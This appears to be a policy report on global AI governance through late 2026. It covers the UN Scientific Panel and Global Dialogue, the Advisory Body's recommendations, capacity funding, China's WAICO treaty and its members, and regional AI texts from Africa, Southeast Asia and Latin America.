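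A government can care about AI and still see little point in a declaration on frontier risks. If it mainly wants computing power and training for its officials, a text about testing the most capable models offers it almost nothing. This explanation fits what developing countries asked for in Geneva. It also makes choice hard to separate from exclusion, because the texts might have offered more if these governments had helped to write them.

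Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two:

| Evidence | Sign of exclusion | Sign of choice | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations and applications | No invitation, or a rejected application | A declined invitation, or no application | Hosts usually name the guests who came, not those who declined |
| Behaviour in open forums | The country attends | It stays away from these too | Nearly 170 states had participants at the Global Dialogue |
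| Use of a right to join | It joins soon after gaining the right | It leaves the right unused | Four Latin American countries have not signed the Council of Europe treaty they helped to draft |
| Response to lower costs | Attendance rises when someone else pays or the meeting is nearby | No change | Six of India's neighbours endorsed a summit text for the first time in New Delhi, but India also chose the guests |

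The first row would settle the most cases and is the easiest to fill in. Switzerland could publish the full list of governments it invites to Geneva in 2027 and their replies. It could also offer to pay for each low-income country to send an AI specialist from its capital. If the specialists came and their governments began to propose changes to the drafts, cost and lack of expertise would look like the main obstacles. If most governments turned the offer down, the case that they stay out or silent by choice would be much stronger.

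## The United Nations forums open to every country

Every UN member state may attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue grew out of the Advisory Body's report, which counted 118 countries outside the other forums and made seven recommendations for new UN bodies and programmes. By December 2026, two of these, the Dialogue and a scientific panel, were operating. The other five were at an earlier stage or had taken a smaller form.

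### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Running, with 40 members since February 2026 and a first report in July |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Running, but only once a year |
| AI standards exchange | Not part of the 2025 resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Capacity development network | Forming, with centres nominated in more than 20 countries |
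| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal when last reported, in September 2026 |
| Global AI data framework | Not agreed; a UN working group deals with data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | No separate office; an existing digital office does much of the work |

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence deliberately kept these proposals modest, and none would let the UN license a model or inspect a developer. Its members thought that monitoring and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew more acute, but they did not recommend an agency to do either. Even if governments had adopted all seven proposals, countries without frontier developers would have gained information, contacts and training, but no power over the companies.

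The standards exchange would have kept a register of definitions and technical standards for evaluating AI systems. By the Advisory Body's count, the main standards organisations had published 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, without agreeing on what words such as "safety" and "fairness" meant. Schoemaker's September 2026 list of what the next UN Secretary-General would inherit included the Panel, the capacity network and the proposed fund, but not a standards exchange. Specialised bodies continue to work on standards, including a study group on AI benchmarking at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

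The experts wanted the data framework to set common rules on where AI training data comes from and how developers may use it. They suggested that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law could start the process. The nearest equivalent is a working group on data governance under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Schoemaker complains that this group and two other initiatives only touch on the subject separately, and that little is still known about the quality and origin of the data behind AI models.

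The AI office was meant to be the "glue" between the other six projects. Its nearest equivalent is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which says it supports coordination across the UN system and deals with digital policy as a whole. The lack of a dedicated AI office may matter less than the missing fund, since an office with a broader remit can still coordinate AI work.

### From the Global Digital Compact to the 2025 resolution

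Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, the same month as the Advisory Body's report. In the Compact, they committed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, asked the Secretary-General for ideas on funding, and agreed to a review three years later.

Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. The result was the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025. It gave both bodies less to do than the Advisory Body had wanted:

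| | Advisory Body's proposal | General Assembly's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's regular work | Annual report and quarterly digests | Annual report, with thematic briefs as the Panel thinks necessary |
| Newly discovered risks | Special reports as they emerge | No special reports, but up to two updates a year to the Assembly |
| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
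| Serious AI incidents | Governments share them voluntarily | Not among the listed subjects |

The losses are greatest for frontier AI, where a new model can change the risks within months. Special reports and incident-sharing were the parts of the plan best suited to sudden changes. They would have most helped countries outside the network of safety institutes, because those countries have few other official sources of early information.

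The resolution also limits both bodies to the non-military domain, so the universal forum excludes armed conflict, the top concern of non-Western experts in the Advisory Body's survey. However, the Advisory Body had itself recommended that its proposed AI office focus on civilian uses.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, Lennon's article for the UN's news service, describes this as unanimous endorsement by all member states, but more exactly, no state asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the United States demanded a vote on another resolution that same morning and cast the only vote against it, so it could have asked for a vote on this one too.

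Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had kept its main demands for meaningful participation and help with building capacity. The European Union had focused on the Panel's scientific independence and on a role for companies, researchers and civil society in the Dialogue.

### The Scientific Panel

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Candidates answered an open call, and governments could also nominate people. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff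 are ineligible, and members must disclose conflicts of interest.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's members come from all five UN regional groups. The resolution calls for geographical balance but sets no quota for any region. Allocating seats in proportion to UN membership would give the African and Asia-Pacific groups 11 each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, the Western group six and Eastern Europe five. Under any allocation, a panel of 40 would leave most countries without a national on it.

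One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. They are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Bengio's appointment gives the UN some of the expertise gathered by the summits and makes the two scientific efforts less likely to contradict each other by accident.

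#### The vote on the members

The General Assembly normally approves such a list without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

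The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what its reports might lead to.

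Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject one and accept the rest.

Paraguay and Tunisia were among the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had counted as outside the smaller forums. A country outside those forums therefore does not necessarily support a universal one, but these are only two exceptions.

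Many of the United States' allies welcomed the appointments. Cyprus did so on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which would move the Panel's work away from frontier risks.

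#### The first report

The Panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 July. Its members wrote it in only three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and called it preliminary. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety.

Several of its findings concern frontier AI directly. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the amount of software work AI agents can do on their own is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, that amount grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The Panel can publish briefs in between, but the first three subjects it chose were the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work.

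The Panel also reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. The other 191 UN members share the remaining 10 per cent or so. The Panel concluded that the gap between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it.

The Assembly had asked for reports that were "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which left Bengio and Ressa little room to recommend policies. They declined to do so, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The Panel gives finance ministries in Bolivia and Germany the same account of the risks, but each ministry still has to work out how to respond.

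Two days after the presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published an article in Tech Policy Press arguing that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. Clear working rules like those the United Kingdom requested would help to answer this criticism. If the Panel were dismissed as political, it would be no use to the governments that depend on it most.

### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

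The Dialogue held its first full session at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. El Salvador was one of the 118 countries outside the earlier forums, and chairing gave it a share in setting the agenda.

#### Who came

Published attendance figures differ, partly because they count different things:

- **163 countries sent delegations**, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which also gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations.
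- **Nearly 170 states had participants**, who numbered more than 4,200 in all, according to EJIL: Talk!
- **More than 170 countries had people there**, according to a Swiss news agency report in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

The first figure is the best measure of government participation, because engineers and campaigners do not represent their governments. If all 163 delegations came from UN members, about 30 of the 193 members entitled to attend sent none, and at least 88 of the 118 countries outside were represented in Geneva.

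#### How it worked

Six months of consultations came first and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking is consistent with governments' own statements, which emphasize access to technology.

The session had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Governments and other organisations could apply to help chair the discussions. According to the United Nations, a government had to apply at the level of a minister or another high-level representative, a demanding requirement for a ministry with no AI team.

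The timetable was also hard on small delegations. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists an hour for the Panel's report on the first morning, then two hours for governments. If all 163 delegations had spoken in those two hours, each would have had about 44 seconds. That afternoon, the sessions on AI's opportunities and on the gaps between countries ran at the same time, so a government with one delegate had to miss one. Joint and written statements helped, but they don't let a country respond to what others have just said.

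#### Who spoke

Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He proposed a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI.

The United States took part despite its vote in February, but at a working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, called for independent science and warned of a race to the bottom.

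An EJIL: Talk! article found that Japan and Türkiye, like the Group of 77 and China, did not mention human rights in their statements. Japan is in the G7, so the disagreement over human rights is not simply between rich and poor countries. The article also found that the statements contained very little on which forum should deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

### What the co-chairs wrote and left open

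The two co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. In it they described four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI could do much for development, but countries have to weigh its risks and build their own capacity, since access alone is not enough.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them requires steady investment.
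3. Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to work together.

Few governments would object to any of these points. The summary contains no deadlines and no limits on what developers may do. It does not specify who would pay for the investment in the second point or which institution would act on the fourth. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs admitted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

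The summary also has a different status from a summit declaration, because the co-chairs draft it themselves under the 2025 resolution, and governments did not negotiate or endorse it. For most countries, participation in the first session therefore meant only attending, which is the weakest form, though the session was open to everyone. That should still count for something. Some participants at a policy meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence the direction of global AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

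### Complaints from civil society

Some of the strongest criticism came from groups in developing countries. Three days before the session, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, argued in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that the many AI summits had failed to deal with corporate power. They pointed out that communities in the South supply minerals, energy, water and low-paid labour for AI but have little say in it.

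The two coalitions wanted the Dialogue to commit to ending "AI extractivism", acting against corporate impunity, setting fair rules on data, and investing public money in computing power for the whole world. They also wanted governments to adopt a principle from climate negotiations that all countries share responsibility but richer ones bear more of the cost. The co-chairs' four points include investment in capacity but nothing as specific as a shared public computing system or a formula for dividing costs.

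Another complaint was about who could take part, since a forum open to every country is not necessarily open to everyone in those countries. Switzerland, speaking for about 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, asked for processes with a genuine role for people outside government, and said the UN should set an example. Marianna Richardson, who attended for a religious network linked to the G20, called the Dialogue a closed meeting whose delegates had gone through a review beforehand (Richardson, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*). Some screening is normal at a UN meeting, and more than 1,000 organisations got in.

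Companies also take part in the UN system through the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of Salesforce launched in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people without internet access. Most UN members are not represented on the commission, but Kazakhstan, Namibia and Togo, all among the 118, are, which gives them unusually direct contact with AI companies.

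### Money for AI capacity

The Advisory Body wanted a global fund of $350 million to $1 billion a year to help countries get computing power, data and training that they could not otherwise afford. At the time, none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. The experts aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that researchers in poorer countries could at least adapt existing models to local needs. They did not promise that the fund would bring any of the largest clusters to those countries.

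In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposed fund into account, but they did not agree to create it. He delivered his report on possible sources of money in July 2025, and the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the Compact, marks this step as completed.

That report, the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five levels, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. Countries at the lowest level lack reliable electricity and internet connections as well as expertise. Those one level up have a few AI specialists, basic computing facilities and often a national strategy. The report describes them as able to take part effectively in international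 discussions on AI governance, which implies that countries at the lowest level are not. It also found that 59 per cent of UN members (about 114 countries) and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

A country needs a minimum of computing power, data and skills to reach the second level, and it must be able to reuse models that others have trained. The report suggests that the poorest countries start with a small local facility and rent the rest through the cloud, with help from aid or charities, because private investors would expect too little profit. It also recommends a national AI centre, which could train officials and represent the country in talks on standards. Such a centre would address the lack of expertise that keeps many delegations silent.

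The UN later proposed a $3 billion fund, enough for between three and eight and a half years at the Advisory Body's suggested rates. But Schoemaker still described the fund as "proposed" in September 2026, two years after the original recommendation, so it could not yet pay for training.

The money governments have pledged for AI in developing countries has mostly gone through separate programmes. The £80 million (about $100 million) for Africa from the Bletchley summit was less than a third of the smallest annual sum the Advisory Body wanted, and it was a single package for one continent. The Secretary-General's report acknowledged many financing announcements over the previous year but called progress towards the fund's aims uneven.

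The Panel and the Dialogue are also short of money. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources. It encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for people from developing countries to travel, and required them to disclose these contributions. Because the money may not arrive, a small country cannot rely on it when planning to attend.

### New York and the 2027 review

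The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as the session's co-chairs. South Korea was in five of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people, was in none.

They have a harder job than their predecessors. The 2025 resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Every UN member could then help to draft an agreed text, a much bigger role than attending a two-day meeting. The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, argued in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the months between the sessions would decide whether broad participation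 led to any common political understanding. Small missions are likely to struggle most during these months, because consultations take far more staff time than a conference.

The agreed text will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly in September 2027. The scope of that review is an open question, and the Compact's wording supports either a narrow or a wide one. According to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, governments promised both to assess progress against the Compact's objectives and to identify "emerging opportunities and challenges for global digital cooperation". A narrow review would only assess progress, by checking which of the Compact's promises the UN had kept. A wide one would also look at the arrangements that have developed around the Compact, including the G7's code, the OECD principles and the network of safety institutes.

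Schoemaker favours a wide review, because it would be the only place where every affected country could judge these arrangements against the same expectations. He fears that a narrow review would be accurate but irrelevant. The groups under review would have no duty to change anything, so even a wide review would only let the absent countries comment. The United States has already called the Dialogue an overreach, and would presumably object to the UN reviewing forums it does not control.

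The President of the General Assembly is due to appoint two diplomats before the review to lead the talks on how it will work. Schoemaker warns that these procedural talks could settle the review's scope before most people notice. A new Secretary-General will also take office on 1 January 2027, during the preparations.

The review could decide the future of the Dialogue as well. The 2025 resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but names only the 2026 and 2027 sessions, and asks the Assembly to consider at the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Panel's current members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has no session scheduled after the 2027 one in New York.

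## Forums led by China, Africa and other regions

Many of the countries missing from the older forums now also have places outside the UN to discuss AI. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its own treaty and is open to any state. African, Southeast Asian and Latin American governments had already written regional texts on AI, which gave them more say than endorsing a summit declaration would. But these texts mostly concern the use of AI and have little to do with the companies that build frontier models.

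### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance (Carnegie Endowment essay, 2026). Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). No country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony a year later (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

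Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and most of the others signed through their ambassadors in China, the ministry later reported.

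All 37 names appear in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The table sorts them by UN regional group, so Russia, which SESEC lists under Asia, appears under Eastern Europe.

| Regional group | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| African | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
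| Asia-Pacific | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Eastern European | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin American and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Western European and Others | None | None |

Of these 37 countries, 28 were among the 118 that the Advisory Body counted as left out of the older forums. Some of the 28, such as Pakistan, have also endorsed none of the four summit texts. WAICO has no members from the Western group.

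China was the first country to ratify the treaty, by a decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the organisation had 38 founding members, one more than in August, but did not name the new member. Xinhua reported that Guo was still talking about preparations for setting up the organisation, so most members had signed up before it was fully running.

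#### Organs and aims

WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. SESEC's summary of the treaty does not cover how the Council votes. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

Each member's influence will depend heavily on the voting rule. If each member had one vote and a majority could decide, the other members could outvote China. If decisions needed consensus, any member, from Lesotho to China, could block a proposal. Under either rule, China will probably have extra influence, because the Secretariat is in Shanghai and China has promised much of the training so far.

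According to SESEC, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has three priorities: to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges; to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and to support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's functions.

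None of these priorities is specifically about frontier AI, although the treaty's aims include reducing risks and promoting safe AI. A working group could take up the testing of advanced models. In a speech the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. But he was describing what governments should do, and WAICO has no known power to inspect a developer or delay a release.

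The most concrete offer so far is China's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight places a year. That could make a big difference in Lesotho or Dominica, where a handful of trained officials may be the whole AI team, but very little difference in countries as large as Pakistan or Ethiopia.

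China also plans to set up AI cooperation centres in several regions and widen access to Mazu, its AI system for warning of dangerous weather. These services may be useful, but countries can receive them without having any say in how China governs AI.

### China's account and its critics

Xi presented WAICO as a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres gave the idea some support at the same conference, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The headline overstates WAICO's novelty, because the Global Partnership on AI has brought governments together since 2020. WAICO is more distinctive in having its own treaty, which any state can join.

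CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, contrasts this openness with the G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD principles, which it sees as tied to shared democratic values. WAICO offers development and access without requiring members to share particular values. The contrast is weaker for the G7's Friends Group, whose loose entry condition allowed Laos and Vietnam to join. Both countries have now signed on to WAICO as well.

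In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO is part of a strategy of building parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He argues that an organisation that trains officials, sets technical standards and coordinates research can gradually affect what governments consider normal. WAICO would not need to replace any other forum, in his view, because its members could carry China's approach into the UN. Caster worries most about "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital space, which he thinks would leave AI governance largely free of human rights law.

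Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, is more doubtful that WAICO will write important rules. She sees it mostly as a grouping of activities that China was already running with individual countries. She expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. For example, a ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model may end up adopting the safety practices that come with it.

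It is too early to tell who is right, since the organisation has yet to produce a standard or a programme. The membership gives some support to the critics. In September 2025, nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group led by China and Russia, issued a declaration on AI, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. All nine have now signed the WAICO treaty, which for them formalises an existing relationship.

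Some WAICO members also belong to forums led by other countries. Six of its Southeast Asian members (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam) are also in the Friends Group that Japan leads. Kenya belongs to both, and to the Western-led network of AI safety institutes. Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chains. These governments seem to be joining several forums at once, which is sensible if each forum offers something different and requires little of its members.

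Some members have said what they want. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that taking part would help promote Russian AI abroad (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). An Indonesian deputy minister stressed "equitable technology transfer". Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO and Pax Silica have different priorities that do not necessarily conflict. Neither government's statement focused on controlling the risks of frontier models.

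#### Large countries that stayed out

India is the most important country absent from WAICO. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* calls its absence a decision to stay out, but Starr gives no official Indian reason and instead points to India's membership of Pax Silica. Other plausible reasons include India's long-running border dispute with China, the AI summit it had hosted five months earlier, and its competition with China for leadership of the developing world. India was also the only member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation that the 2025 AI declaration did not name as a backer, so its distance from China's AI diplomacy predates WAICO.

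Bangladesh, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Thailand and Türkiye are not on SESEC's list either. Their reasons are even less clear, and absence in an organisation's first months is weak evidence that a country refused to join. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Chinese official as saying that Beijing intends to expand the membership greatly. It would be stronger evidence of refusal if Nigeria and Egypt were still not members in two or three years.

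India's absence also weakens the claim that WAICO represents the Global South. Chatham House describes all 29 original signatories as Global South countries, but they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. A Chinese estimate quoted by SESEC puts the 37 members' share of the world's land and population at nearly half, though more than a third of those people live in China.

### The capacity-building resolution

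China began this diplomacy at the UN before it proposed an organisation. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on international cooperation to build AI capacity without a vote. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. China had co-sponsored the American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI three months earlier, so the two governments could still support each other's resolutions at that point.

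The resolution called for help with skills, infrastructure and research, and for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. The call for an open business environment was easy to read as criticism of US limits on advanced chip exports, although the text named no country. WAICO's aims include very similar wording. The resolution covers only civilian AI and, like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, creates no legal duty for states or companies.

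In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN to follow up on the resolution. Such groups are informal and cannot bind anyone, but their members hold meetings and workshops and sometimes coordinate their positions. Zambia was among the 118 countries outside the older forums, and it later became one of WAICO's first members. GMT8 Press (2025) reported that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's declaration welcomed both the resolution and the group.

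This work is probably the clearest case of China offering developing countries the kind of help they later requested at the Global Dialogue. It also gives China a group of sympathetic governments in UN negotiations. Blablová expects WAICO to serve the same purpose permanently.

### Regional texts

Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America have agreed several AI texts among themselves. None is legally binding.

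| Text | Who agreed it | Main subject | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago Declaration (October 2023) | Latin American and Caribbean governments | Ethical AI and regional cooperation | Not a focus |
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (February 2024) | Southeast Asian digital ministers | Responsible use of AI by organisations | Little in the original, more in a 2025 supplement |
| African Union AI strategy (July 2024) | African Union's Executive Council | Development, skills and harms to African societies | Not a focus |
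| Africa Declaration on AI (April 2025) | 49 of the African Union's 55 members | Investment, computing power, data and talent | Not a focus |

#### Africa

The African Union's strategy is the most developed of these texts. Okolo and Raji describe its five main areas: using AI for development, building infrastructure and skills, reducing risks, working with industry, and cooperating within Africa and beyond. Dozens of experts from across the continent contributed, so African governments and specialists set this agenda themselves.

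The strategy sorts risks by the kind of harm that AI could do to African societies, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous their use is. There are four categories:

- **Environmental risks**, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies.
- **System-level risks**, such as bias, discrimination and failures to protect data.
- **Structural risks**, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
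- **Risks to African values**, such as disinformation, damage to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

The environmental category reflects African experience. Okolo and Raji connect it to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, which they blame mainly on companies from richer countries. A forum of countries that host the data centres and mine the minerals has good reason to make the environment a high priority, but it was not a main concern at Bletchley.

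The strategy's risk categories do not include loss of control over advanced AI systems or their use in cyberattacks. Some of the listed risks still apply to frontier models, which can produce disinformation in large quantities. But the strategy addresses these risks from the perspective of AI users. An African government can train its officials or restrict a harmful use at home, but the developer decides whether to change the model itself.

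Okolo and Raji see the strategy as a foundation for a binding African instrument later. For now, any legal force has to come from national laws, and few African countries are close to having an AI law. Four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One would require risk assessments and set penalties but lacks detailed technical requirements. In Kenya, a bill drafted by the country's robotics society would introduce licensing, but critics say it has no effective means of enforcement. Both countries' bills were still pending when Okolo and Raji wrote in 2025.

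The Africa Declaration came out of a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. Its best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawn from public, private and charitable sources. The fund would be 20 times the size of the global fund that the UN later proposed. The $60 billion was a target, not money already raised, and reaching it would depend heavily on investors outside Africa. If African countries raised even a small part of it, they could rent or build enough computing power to adapt existing models to their own languages. That would not make them frontier developers, whose largest data centres can each cost tens of billions of dollars.

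#### Southeast Asia and Latin America

The ASEAN guide gives practical advice to organisations that design or deploy AI. It covers familiar principles such as transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and suggests how a company might apply them, for example by deciding how closely a person should supervise an automated decision. The guide deals mostly with older kinds of AI. In January 2025, ASEAN brought the guidance closer to frontier AI by adding a supplement on generative AI, with recommendations on testing and incident reporting.

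Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a confidential draft of ASEAN's guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, while the EU was lobbying Asian governments to adopt stricter rules. The resulting guide was voluntary and friendly to business. ASEAN's members may have preferred that anyway, since several want to attract data centres. But the companies had a better chance to influence the guide than most ASEAN members had to influence the Bletchley Declaration.

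The Santiago Declaration draws on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Its signatories supported principles such as human oversight, non-discrimination and sustainability, and agreed to work towards a regional council on AI. A standing council would have been the most useful result, because the region has no equivalent of the African Union to continue the work between ministers' meetings. The declaration contains no specific requests to the companies that build the most capable models.

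A regional text can still help its members at global meetings. Delegations from the same region can arrive with an agreed position, so a small ministry does not need to write its own. A negotiator from Uruguay or Laos will have more influence with the region behind them. The benefit depends on the region agreeing, though, and Latin American governments differ widely on how strictly to regulate AI.

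### BRICS and the G20

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a separate statement on AI governance at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI in its own way. They also supported open-source AI and fairer access to technology. The statement placed no obligations on developers.

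These positions overlap heavily with WAICO's, and seven BRICS members have signed its treaty: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates have not. India also took over the BRICS presidency for 2026, which put it in charge of the group's agenda. China can count on BRICS to make broad statements about fairness and sovereignty, but less so to support an organisation based in Shanghai.

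The G20 would be the natural place to discuss frontier AI, since its members include the United States, China and the African Union. South Africa used its 2025 presidency mainly to promote development. The declaration from the Johannesburg summit that November supported an "AI for Africa" initiative to widen access to computing power, train specialists and build more representative datasets. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, boycotted the summit and so took no part in agreeing the text.

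The G20 presidency then passed to the United States. In November 2025 President Donald Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit, planned for December in Miami. The South African government replied that it was a member in its own right and would not take part during the American presidency. The United States promised less regulation and more technological innovation, a sharp change from South Africa's agenda of development and inclusion.

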